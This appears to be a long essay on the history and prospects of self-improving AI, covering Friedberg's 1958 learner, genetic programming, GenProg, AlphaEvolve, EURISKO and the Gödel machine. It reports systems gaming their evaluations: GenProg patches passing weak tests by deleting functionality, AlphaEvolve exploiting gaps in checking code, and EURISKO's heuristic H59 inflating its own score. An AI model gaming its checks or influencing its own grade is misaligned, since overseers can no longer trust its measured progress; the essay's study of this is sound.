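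Clune's recommendation was fairly modest. He expected hand-built systems to do better in the near to middle term, and was very uncertain which approach would reach general AI first. But he thought automated improvement was roughly as promising, and the field was mostly committed to hand-built systems, so he wanted a substantial share of the effort to move. That case weakens as automated improvement attracts more work. The size of Chen and colleagues' survey suggests that it is no longer neglected, though few of the papers in the survey are as ambitious as Clune's proposal.

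### Automation with a fixed improver

Many of these arguments favour automation in general, so a natural middle position is to automate improvement as widely as possible but have humans design the improver and the evaluator. This position adds a fixed evaluator to the architectural version of the thesis.

AIDE² comes close to this in practice, although its developers call it recursive self-improvement. Its outer agent was a human-engineered product that stayed the same throughout the main run. Under a fixed rule, the highest-graded agent became the starting point for the next rewrite, and the research agents never saw the private scores behind their grades. This arrangement produced all seven improvements.

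This protects the improver from bad rewrites. It also keeps the measure the same, so engineers can compare scores from different rounds. They can still upgrade the improver themselves when a better base model appears. Yampolskiy uses the term "indirect recursive improvement" for the wider loop in which people use steadily better software to build better AI. He doesn't count it as true self-improvement because the scientists themselves are not enhanced.

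The main drawback is delay. If the loop discovers an agent that would make a better improver, the discovery doesn't speed up later rounds until somebody puts that agent in charge. Srikanth and colleagues propose doing so only when the new agent drives improvement more effectively than the agent that produced it. They tested one discovered agent this way, but the result was inconclusive, with only three runs on each side. Regular promotions of this kind would turn the middle position into a slow, supervised form of self-modification. The middle position also shares a weakness with the more ambitious designs, since a product can learn to exploit a fixed evaluator just as an improver can.

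### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, which no experiment can settle. The rest comes down to questions of fact:

1. Did the early systems fail because their proposals were poor? If better proposers keep finding improvements where weaker ones stall, the old record should count for little. If both stall at about the same point, the sceptics' induction still has force.
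2. Does self-modification beat other uses of the same money? An agent might double its score by editing itself and still do no better than the original agent with the same budget for extra attempts. The research-priority version depends more on this question than on any other.
3. Does the improver get better at making improvements? One way to find out is a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same system with the same budget. If the later one does no better, the middle position gives up very little by keeping the improver fixed.
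4. How quickly do the gains run out? Advocates of self-modification don't need them to continue for ever, but an intelligence explosion needs each round to make the following rounds easier by more than the remaining problems get harder.
5. How much of AI development can such a loop take over? The laboratories' own figures on AI-written code bear on this, but only for the part of the work that is code.
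6. Do the checks on changes hold? The tests have to catch harmful edits, including those whose effects appear only later, and the system must not be able to influence its own grade. Both the advocates and the people in the middle need this to be true. If it isn't, rising scores can't settle the other questions either, because nobody will know whether the system has improved.

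## Fixed improvers working on other programs, from 1958 to AlphaEvolve

If an improver that never changes can already produce good programs, a designer has less reason to let one rewrite itself. Researchers have been building these fixed improvers since the 1950s. The first did worse than guessing, but Google now runs code from AlphaEvolve, a recent one, in its data centres. Comparing them helps show whether the early failures came from poor proposals.

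### Friedberg's learning machine

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried at an IBM research centre to get a computer to find its own method for a task. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported the results in January 1958. Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a much simpler computer, called Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". Herman ran programs of 64 instructions on a small memory of single bits. The teacher set a problem and checked the answer, and the learner altered the program. One problem was to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and store the result in a particular place.

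Friedberg wanted the learner to favour whichever instructions had most often been present at a success. It worked roughly like this:

1. For each of the 64 places in the program, the learner held two candidate instructions, one of them in use.
2. Herman ran the program, and the teacher reported success or failure.
3. After a success, the learner raised the score of every instruction in use.
4. After failures, it swapped candidates in one place at a time, guided by their scores. Now and then it threw a candidate out and put a random instruction in its place.

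The learner changed only Herman's program, never its own rules for scoring and swapping, so it was a fixed improver. People at the time nevertheless described the system as a machine modifying its own instructions.

The machine eventually solved its problems, but Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was "not satisfied by the way it came about". He thought he was about as close to his goal as the first man to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio. According to *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of.

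The same paper pointed out that harder tasks would be hopeless. If a simple task takes 300,000 trials, a program that must get two such tasks right at once to get any credit would need an expected 300,000 × 300,000, or 90 billion, trials. It would need only 600,000 if it could learn them one after the other. The paper estimated that the compound task would take perhaps a million hours of computer time.

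Other experiments of this kind went faster. A table in the *Proceedings of the Western Joint Computer Conference* (1959) gives medians of 548 to 9,266 trials before a routine learned its task, depending on the set-up. Some of the runs used twin routines. Once one twin had learned the task, the other had to find a quicker way of doing it, so the programs went on improving after the first solution. This method was no faster than demanding a high standard from the start.

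In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the original design. They also ran versions that did not score individual instructions, and concluded from the comparison that such scoring can help a machine learn.

Minsky disagreed, writing in a 1961 survey of the field that Friedberg's first machine had taken "of the order of 1000 times longer than pure chance would expect". The figure fits the other evidence. If the machine needed several hundred thousand trials, blind guessing should have needed several hundred, which is plausible for such an easy task. The factor of 1,000 applies only to the 1958 machine, and Minsky described the revised machines of 1959 as only a little worse than chance. He thought each revision had helped by making the search take bigger steps, which made it more like random guessing. He wanted to see a result better than chance before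 anyone claimed that the scoring worked.

He found one success in the 1959 work, where the researchers split a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order of difficulty. But that demonstration didn't use the scores.

### Why small edits gave nothing to follow

A learning method that changes one instruction at a time can do worse than guessing, because it mostly tests near-copies of a program that has just failed, and most of those fail too. Suppose one random program in 500 solves the task. Drawing a new program at random each time will take about 500 tests. If the learning method needs a thousand tests to get clear of each bad program, it will take about 500,000.

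Stepwise search works well when small changes bring small gains, as when someone tunes a radio by ear. But most single changes to a program either make no difference or break something. Minsky called this the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills with sheer sides, because performance stays level across many changes and then drops suddenly.

The AND problem shows how misleading the signal can be. A program that always answers 0 is right for three of the four possible inputs. To correct it, several instructions have to change together, so that the program reads both bits, combines them and stores the answer. A program with only some of those changes may well score 75% or lower. The learner keeps rewarding the instructions that produce the constant 0, along with any idle instructions in the program.

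Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so scoring instructions one by one was unlikely to work well. His criticism applies both to the learner, which proposed changes without regard to their purpose, and to the teacher, which gave it little information by reporting only success or failure. Letting the learner rewrite its own rules would not obviously have fixed either problem, because it would have had to evaluate the new rules using the same reports.

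### Programs that breed

Genetic programming was the main attempt to do better. It runs a population of programs, selects the better ones, and varies and combines their code to produce new programs. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, trace the idea back to Alan Turing and count Friedberg's machine as an important early attempt. In the 1960s, Lawrence Fogel had some success evolving very simple machines instead of full programs. The modern method dates from a 1992 book by the computer scientist John Koza.

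Koza represented a program as a tree. The formula (x × y) − (x + 2), for example, has a minus sign at the top and two branches, one for each bracket. To mutate a formula, the system cuts off a branch and grows a random one in its place. To cross two formulas, it swaps a branch of one for a branch of the other. If it replaces x + 2 with 3 × y, the result is (x × y) − (3 × y). The new tree is always a valid formula, so the system never has to try programs that won't run. Its output can still be very different from the original's. At x = 4 and y = 5, the old formula gives 14 and the new one gives 5.

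Koza seems to have had an objection like Minsky's in mind. McDermott and O'Reilly report that he kept mutation to a minimum to make clear that the method differed from random search. He also set up many test problems, such as finding a formula to fit a set of data points. That problem suits the method because a formula that comes close to the points can score better than one that misses them widely.

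Researchers have used genetic programming to design an antenna for use in space, and since 2004 an annual competition has given awards for evolved designs that match or beat human ones. In these applications, people chose the building blocks and wrote the measure of success.

The ordinary form of the method is another fixed improver, because the evolutionary process normally can't change the operators that cut and swap branches, even though they are also code. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a variant in which the operators evolve too. Nobody can generally predict what such a system will do. The only way to find out whether a new operator is good is to run it and measure the programs it produces, so this variant also depends on measurement.

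### Repairing and speeding up existing software

Breeding a large program from nothing remained far too hard. From the late 2000s, researchers got further by starting with existing software, an approach they call genetic improvement. Langdon and Harman (2015), in *Optimizing Existing Software with Genetic Programming*, applied it to Bowtie2, a program of about 50,000 lines that matches fragments of DNA to a reference genome. Their system had no built-in knowledge of biology. It deleted, copied and replaced lines, using only code that was already in the program, and found a version that ran 70 times faster on average, with results at least as good as the original's. They specialised the program for a particular kind of human DNA data, so other users shouldn't expect the same gain.

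Program repair looked just as promising. A system called GenProg took a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program failed. It concentrated its edits on the statements that ran during the failing test, and it copied replacement statements from elsewhere in the same program, assuming that a programmer who made a mistake in one place had probably done the right thing in another. It accepted a patch if the program then passed all the tests. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, reported that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 real bugs for about $8 each in rented computing time.

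Most of those repairs did not fix the bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*, re-examined the patches and found that GenProg had properly passed the tests on only 18 of the 105 bugs. Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. Only two of the 18 bugs had a patch that fixed the fault. The overwhelming majority of the patches they examined, from GenProg and two similar systems, amounted to deleting some of what the program did. For example, if a program crashes while handling a certain kind of file, a patch can stop the crash by removing the code that handles it. Qi, Long and colleagues also built a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

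Qi, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair*, repeated the old comparison with random search by replacing GenProg's evolutionary search with random edits of the same kinds. Random search needed fewer attempts on 23 of 24 bugs, probably for the reason Minsky gave. When a program fails one test out of a hundred, a half-right patch usually still fails that test, so it scores no higher than the original program and evolutionary search has no basis for selecting it.

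The improver stayed fixed in all this work. Bad results still occurred, but they were easier to diagnose because the researchers could rerun the same improver with better tests, or with random search in place of evolution, and see which part was at fault.

### Language models as the source of changes

A language model trained on a great deal of human code can propose several related edits at once. Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, measured how much this helps. They planted between one and five bugs in a short program that decides whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd, then compared how often a single random mutation from genetic programming and a single edit proposed by a language model fixed every bug. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with each added bug and reached zero at five bugs. The language model's success rate held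 up until the fifth bug.

This experiment is close to a direct test of the claim about weak proposers, because only the source of the proposals changed, while the task and the check stayed the same. It tested single edits to a tiny program of a very familiar kind, so we can infer little from it about large software. But it shows that a better proposer can cross the gaps that stopped Friedberg's learner.

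AlphaEvolve puts such a proposer inside an evolutionary loop. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), who built it at Google DeepMind, describe it in *AlphaEvolve*:

1. An engineer marks the parts of a program that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs the program and returns one or more scores.
2. The system draws some earlier programs from an archive and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
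3. A model from Google's Gemini family proposes edits. A small, fast model supplies most of the proposals, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator tests the edited program, usually on easy cases first, so that it can discard hopeless candidates cheaply.
5. Promising programs go into the archive, and the loop starts again.

Apart from the language model, an evolutionary programmer of the 1990s would have recognised all of this.

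AlphaEvolve produced a rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory before its processors are fully used, the remaining processor capacity is wasted. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google chose the rule over a neural network trained by trial and error, partly because the rule performed better and partly because it is a short piece of code that engineers can read and debug.

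AlphaEvolve also sped up Gemini's own training by finding a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total fell by less because the operation was only a small part of training, an example of Amdahl's law. A 23% gain in speed shortens an operation by about 19%, so if that saved 1% of the total, the operation must have accounted for only about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save.

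Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, so this is a small loop. The developers called such gains moderate and said they would take months to feed back into a better version of AlphaEvolve. As with the compiler that compiles itself, a cheaper model proposes better edits only if somebody spends the savings on improving it.

Outsiders can't check these figures, which come from the company, but they can check AlphaEvolve's mathematical results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 required when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon derived a version of the 48-step method that doesn't need complex numbers. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth.

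Later work has mostly confirmed that the method is useful. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. It was also good at exploiting gaps in the checking code, such as tolerance for small numerical errors, so they had to write their checks carefully. In 2026 Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used it to raise the known lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers by one each. A Ramsey number is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either a group of a given size who all know one another or a group of another given size who are all strangers. Such bounds can stand for many years, so even an increase of one is not trivial.

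An independent study, *Simple Baselines Are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), compared evolutionary systems like AlphaEvolve with much simpler ways of using a language model, on mathematical bounds, agent design and machine-learning competitions. The simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary ones in all three areas. On the mathematical problems, success depended mainly on how people had set up the search and what knowledge they had put in the prompt. AlphaEvolve's developers had reported that performance dropped when they removed the evolutionary loop, but they had tested this on only two problems. The loop may well help on some problems and not on others. Either way, the language model and the people who framed the problem deserve much of the credit.

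### How much this supports the middle position

Friedberg's learner, GenProg and AlphaEvolve all propose a change, test it and use the result to choose what to try next, but they draw their proposals from very different sources. Friedberg's learner used random instructions. GenProg reused code from elsewhere in the program it was repairing, which was a big advantage because a programmer had written that code for a purpose. AlphaEvolve uses a model trained on an enormous amount of human code and includes earlier attempts and their scores in its prompts.

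The evaluators changed as well, though less steadily. Friedberg's teacher could only report success or failure. Langdon and Harman could measure running time, which can show small gains. Many of AlphaEvolve's best results are on problems with exact numerical scores, such as the number of multiplications or the amount of wasted processor capacity. GenProg shows the danger of poor tests, because its proposals were decent but it still produced many patches that just deleted functionality.

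Computers also became vastly faster between 1958 and 2025, so we can't tell from the history alone how much of the progress came from better proposals. The experiment with planted bugs partly separates the two effects, as does Novikov and colleagues' comparison of AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, a similar Google DeepMind system from 2023. FunSearch evolved a single short function, needed millions of proposals from its language model and didn't benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve edits whole files, can manage with thousands of proposals and does better with better models. Extra computing power can't easily explain why AlphaEvolve needs so many fewer attempts.

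Weak proposals were therefore probably a large part of what went wrong in the early systems. That weakens the argument from past failures, but the recent gains still favour the middle position, since they came from fixed improvers. They also give some support to the research-priority version of the thesis, because if most of the gain came from better language models and carefully written evaluators, funding those is likely to do more good than funding work on making the loop rewrite itself.

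AlphaEvolve has an optional feature that allows a modest form of self-modification: the language model writes instructions for its own prompts, and the system evolves these instructions alongside the programs. Results got worse when the developers turned this feature off. The evidence is weak, again coming from two problems, but it suggests that a strictly fixed improver may perform worse. Someone who holds the middle position could reasonably accept evolving prompts, which a person can read, and still refuse to let the system edit its search code or its evaluator.

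These experiments show that fixed improvers are good enough to be worth money to Google, at least where a computer can score the results. They don't show that fixed improvers are better than self-modifying ones, because none of them compares the two on the same budget. The improver was also fixed only within each run. People replaced it many times between 1958 and 2025, and most of the progress came from those replacements. Lenat had tried to get a program, EURISKO, to make such replacements itself in the early 1980s.

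## EURISKO and the rules that rewrote rules

EURISKO was Lenat's second attempt at a program that makes discoveries. His Stanford University thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), describes the first, also called AM, which did simple mathematical research. AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing and investigating new concepts. It worked from an agenda, a list of small tasks ranked by priority, each with the reasons for doing it. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that in an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including arithmetic, and theorems such as the unique factorisation of numbers into primes.

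AM defined each concept with a short Lisp program and invented concepts by editing these programs. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of a test for whether two sets are equal. The test picks an element of one set, checks that the other set contains it, removes it from both and repeats until nothing is left. AM dropped the check, so the new version removed an element from each set and repeated. Two sets now passed if they had the same number of elements, because they ran out at the same time. This edit led AM to the concept of a set's size.

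AM's heuristics never changed, so it was a fixed improver. Its progress slowed as its concepts got further from the ones it had started with. It had no way to tell in advance, for example, that unique factorisation would matter more than Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). A mathematician who moves into a new field picks up rules of thumb for it, but AM couldn't. Lenat thought this was AM's main deficiency, and he conceived EURISKO in 1976 to fix it.

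### How EURISKO worked

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stored its heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on. Each concept had a record, called a unit, with named slots for its properties. A mathematical operation, a spaceship's gun and a heuristic each had a unit. A heuristic's slots held its conditions, actions and past performance. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply, and another held a slower, more exact test.

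The program ran three nested loops. It chose a topic, such as number theory or games, took the top task from that topic's agenda, and ran the heuristics that seemed relevant to the task. Afterwards it recorded the time spent and the results. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

Each unit also had a Worth, a score from 0 to 1,000. In a war game that EURISKO played, the energy gun started with a Worth of 500 and fell to 100, because ships that relied on it kept losing to well-armoured ones. A separate score for how useful the unit had been to the program itself fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent some time comparing the gun with other weapons and gained little. Heuristics gained and lost Worth similarly. Very general ones, such as "generate and test", scored low because they seldom produced anything useful.

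Because heuristics were ordinary units, one heuristic could edit another. Lenat traces what happened to a heuristic called H12:

1. EURISKO had used H12 many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operation with a long record of success, so it put "generalise H12" on an agenda.
2. When the task reached the top, a further heuristic found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND. It made a new version with OR instead.
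3. EURISKO tried out the new version. The quick test passed much more often, but the exact test didn't, so the change mostly wasted time.
4. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another was never to generalise the slot for the quick test.
5. Most of these rules were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and kept records of how they did. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of the one about the quick test.

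The edit failed because changing AND to OR lets many more cases pass a test. If two independent conditions each hold in 10% of cases, the share that passes rises from 1% to 19%. The new rules were a lasting change to how EURISKO proposed edits, so this is a small but real case of a system modifying its own improver.

Some edits worked better. One heuristic, R26 in Lenat's numbering, tended to trigger a lot of computation. EURISKO applied R26 to R26 itself and got a version that ran only when there was plenty of computing time. The new version's Worth rose, the original's fell, and EURISKO eventually archived the original.

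Heuristics could also write new heuristics. One looked for slots that could hold the same type of value, then wrote a heuristic that recommended studying cases where the values were equal. Applied to functions, it produced the advice to see what happens when both inputs are the same, which gives doubling for addition and squaring for multiplication. But AM had already used this advice, along with several other heuristics that Lenat shows EURISKO deriving. AM couldn't write heuristics, so Lenat must have supplied them. The derivations are therefore weaker evidence that EURISKO could find good heuristics its designer hadn't already thought of.

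### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO's best-known results came from Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in the science-fiction series Traveller. Each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, and the rules run to more than a hundred pages. A ship has about 50 parameters, each with about ten possible values, so there are roughly 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Tactics matter little, and the better fleet usually wins.

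Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game. He gave EURISKO a convential starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous weapon. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle against an earlier version and looked for differences that might explain which fleet won. It turned these differences into design rules and checked them against past battles. If more than one rule remained, it designed new fleets to test them against each other. The alterations were random at first, but the design rules later guided them.

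After 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy's twenty large ships would sink about 15 ships in the first exchange and lose five of their own. After the second exchange, EURISKO had 70 ships left and the enemy had 11. The fleet also included a tiny ship that nobody could hit. In a losing battle, it could stay in front while the rest withdrew for repairs, and then the fight would start again.

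The fleet won the 1981 United States national tournament, which had six knockout rounds. Its second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Lenat later told the journalist George Johnson that he "never did actually play Traveller by hand". The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes, but the new rules opened others. One involved a damaged ship that sank itself so that it wouldn't slow down the fleet. EURISKO won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and unarmoured.

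According to the entry on EURISKO that Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox edited for the forum LessWrong, the organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered again, and he agreed not to.

Each morning Lenat went through EURISKO's overnight results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. In effect, he was part of both the evaluator and the promotion rule. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said that neither could have won alone. By his account, all the innovative designs came from the program, but he sometimes recognized the significance of a design when the program did not, and he caught errors that would have wasted a lot of its time. The percentages are his impression, since he didn't compare runs with and without his help.

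These wins are good evidence that the program could improve a product, and weaker evidence that it improved its own ability to make improvements. One design rule it learned, that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not quite there, was still useful in 1982, when it quickly led to a ship with almost no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet. To measure how much such rules helped, Lenat would have had to run the 1982 design twice, once with the rules from 1981 and once without them. He did report a comparison of this kind in a simulation of biological evolution, where progress almost stopped when mutations were random and was rapid when learned heuristics guided them, but he gave no figures.

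### Mathematics, circuits and its own code

In mathematics, EURISKO repeated many of AM's results. It started with about 200 concepts and ran for about 500 hours, during which it considered another thousand concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that great mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find.

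He was happier with EURISKO's work on three-dimensional computer chips, which took about ten times as much computing time as the fleets. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. One of these, a simple device that computed two logical functions at once, became a basic building block for the group's designs. Physicists had not yet settled on standard solutions in this area, so a program had more to find. An expert, James Gibbons of Stanford, had steered the work away from an unproductive level of detail early on.

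EURISKO also had units for about half of its own functions, so it could edit some of its own code. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two items are the same object in memory, and a slower test, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. The program found that EQ could often replace EQUAL and tried replacing it in its own code. Most of these replacements caused bugs, and most in the other direction were useless, but occasionally one was an improvement. The work also uncovered a small bug in the Lisp system, which its maintainers fixed.

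Other edits did more damage. EURISKO found a way to overwrite part of Lisp's basic data objects, which destroyed the environment it was running in, and Lenat had trouble preventing this. He had originally represented the program's control loops as units so that it could rewrite them, but he reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs". In 1983 he blamed the program's inadequate grasp of programming and of learning, an explanation close to the modern argument about weak proposers.

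EURISKO's heuristics could also inflate their own scores. An early one, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this hard to stop because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have edited any safeguard he put there. He eventually placed a small core of code where the rest of the program couldn't change it. Recent agents that influence their own evaluation raise the same problem.

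Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that EURISKO had written. EURISKO had written this one too, and happened to delete it among the first.

These episodes support the architectural version of the advice to avoid self-modification more than the research-priority version. Lenat began with a design that let the program rewrite almost anything, and within a few years he had made part of the program off limits to modification. He still thought it was worthwhile to let heuristics rewrite one another.

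### Why edits to heuristics made less sense than edits to concepts

Lenat had assumed that he could treat heuristics like any other subject. If AM could discover useful concepts in mathematics, a similar program ought to discover useful heuristics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, concluded in 1984 that this was much harder than it had looked, and that the difficulty helped to explain AM's success. The EURISKO paper sets out the reasoning in more detail:

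1. AM seemed to explore mathematics, but it actually explored short Lisp programs. It edited a program and then assumed that the result defined a concept.
2. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so many useful concepts have very short definitions in it. For example, one definition checks that something is a set and that all its elements are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a sensible new concept.
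3. As AM built concepts out of other concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The same kinds of edit now produced useful results less often.
4. Heuristics were in this position from the start. Each had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and many of these blocks were more than a page long. Small edits usually produced useless heuristics, and often harmful ones.
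5. Lenat broke up the blocks. He looked for actions that many heuristics had in common, such as printing a result at the end, and gave each its own slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the old edits began to produce good heuristics again.

The length of a definition matters so much because each added choice multiplies the number of possibilities. If each choice has ten options, random search would find a particular definition with three choices about once in 1,000 tries, but one with six choices only about once in a million. A better set of slots can express the same idea with fewer choices. It also specifies what kind of code belongs in each place, so an edit is more likely to make sense.

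Friedberg's machine failed because of the same difficulty, gaining nothing from small changes to its programs. Lenat's remedy was to change the language in which the program wrote its rules, without making the proposer cleverer. EURISKO made some of these changes itself. It split an overloaded slot for the parts of a circuit into separate slots for gates, wires and so on, and on average it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. But Lenat did much of the redesign over six years, so any improvement in EURISKO's ability to write heuristics was partly his work.

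The diagnosis is plausible, but Lenat didn't test it properly. He used it to explain why EURISKO did well in some fields and badly in others, and admitted that the argument was circular because he had derived the diagnosis from those same results. His two 1983 papers also differ in emphasis. One identifies AM's key deficiency as the lack of heuristics for making heuristics, while the other says that an appropriate representation is even more necessary.

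### What other researchers could check

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AI researchers often built impressive programs without clearly stating what they contributed to theory. They used AM as their example because its techniques were obscure despite its performance. They argued that other researchers couldn't build on work like this.

In his reply, Lenat agreed with the moral but wished they had picked somebody else's program. He admitted some sloppiness in his thesis and explained that its 243 listed heuristics were really about 150 pieces of code, some very large. He denied that any of the code was there just to produce particular results. He also made clear that much of AM's power came from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs, which a reader of the English versions of the heuristics could easily miss.

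Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, made a related criticism in an online discussion in 1987. He considered AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and novel, but also a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. The criticism also applies to EURISKO. Much of the later argument is about why it stalled, but we don't know when or how sharply it did, because Lenat's 1983 papers don't record how many useful heuristics it found in each month or each hundred hours. In those papers, Lenat reported that it was still improving.

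Ken Haase, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to rebuild the work in a program called CYRANO. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) noted that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed. He came to see programs like EURISKO as searches that change their own search space, since every new concept becomes material for later ones. Such a search can continue only if new concepts are consistent with the old ones and as easy to edit and combine. CYRANO therefore kept an explicit record of which concepts depended on which. Haase's account agrees with Lenat's about the importance of representation, but it is also an argument about design rather than a measurement.

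For decades hardly anyone could investigate further, because Lenat kept the source code private. After he died in 2023, the password protection was removed from his files in SAILDART, a public archive of Stanford's early AI work. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how enthusiasts found AM there, along with files for EURISKO and Traveller. In the online code repository *EURISKO*, a programmer who uses the name seveno4 has published a version that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revival of the Lisp system of the time, reportedly with almost no changes.

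So EURISKO was a real program, and outsiders can now read its heuristics and watch them run. Reproducing its results would be harder. Repeating the Traveller win would require the 1981 rules, over a thousand hours of computing on the original hardware (far less on a modern machine) and some substitute for the work Lenat did each morning. The recovered files may not be enough either, because Lenat did much of the later work in a memory image that he saved and reloaded for years on a Xerox machine, and a former colleague believes that image is permanently lost.

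### Three readings of the failure

A talented researcher spent years on EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own heuristics, and got some clever designs but no sustained self-improvement. This suggests that a program needs more than access to its own rules to keep improving, but it is poor evidence against self-modification in general, because it comes from one program, much of the selection was done by hand, and there was no version with frozen heuristics for comparison.

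Lenat thought EURISKO knew too little. People had to enter concepts and starting heuristics for every new field, such as the 146 units for Traveller. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge in a form that a program could reason with. One of its original purposes was to supply EURISKO with general knowledge. After some forty years, Cyc has not led to general AI. That counts against this way of supplying knowledge, but EURISKO may still have needed more knowledge than it had.

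The remaining possibility is that EURISKO was bad at programming. This fits the failed edits to its control loops and the many bugs in its Lisp code. It fits the Traveller results less well, because those came from changing ship parameters, which takes no programming skill.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about these readings in 2008, during a longer debate about whether AI could improve itself explosively. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He thought it stalled because it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. Its edits were either close to blind or the product of simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others. He didn't think EURISKO's stall was much evidence about how an AI that understood its own design would do.

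Hanson replied that anyone who admired EURISKO so much should take seriously the lesson its creator drew from it. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that clever architecture is overrated. If that is right, progress depends on accumulating a great deal of knowledge, and a small team is less likely to get far ahead with one new idea. Yudkowsky answered that what Cyc stored was hardly knowledge. He suggested replacing all its English labels with meaningless symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well after that change, but he thought Cyc would be left with little beyond some simple mathematics and logic.

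Language models can't easily settle this argument because they combine knowledge with programming skill. If an agent built on one gets past the point where EURISKO stalled, either could be the reason. The recovered code allows a narrower test of the method itself. Someone could run EURISKO twice on the same task for the same number of hours, once with its heuristics frozen and once with them open to change, without pruning either run by hand. If the frozen version did as well, rewriting rules would have contributed little even to EURISKO's successes.

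## How a system can know that a change is an improvement

EURISKO depended on Lenat to go through its new heuristics each morning and delete the bad ones. Without someone doing this, a system has to prove that a change will help, or try the change and measure what happens. Schmidhuber has worked on both approaches. His Gödel machine rewrites itself only after finding a proof, while an earlier method of his keeps the changes that improve results when tried.

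### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that can rewrite any of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites. Its initial software has four parts:

1. A problem solver, which deals with the outside world. It can be any existing learning program, even a poor one.
2. A proof searcher, which runs alongside the problem solver and looks for useful rewrites.
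3. Axioms, the statements from which every proof starts. They describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs of each operation and whatever the designers know about the environment.
4. A utility function, which defines the goal. Typically, it is the total reward that the machine can expect to collect during the rest of its life.

The searcher tries out small programs that propose a rewrite and build a proof about it line by line. A program can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording something in the machine's memory, so it can't produce an invalid proof. The machine installs the rewrite if a proof arrives at a line of this form:

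u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the current program at time t)

Here u is expected utility. The condition is hard to meet because "keep running" includes the search for better rewrites. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of reward an hour. A rewrite would raise this to 1.1 units an hour but delete the proof searcher, so switching would yield 1,100 units. If the searcher would otherwise find a way to double the reward after 100 hours, waiting would yield 100 + (900 × 2), or 1,900 units, so the machine should wait. A rewrite that kept the searcher would leave the later gain available. Schmidhuber expected limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones.

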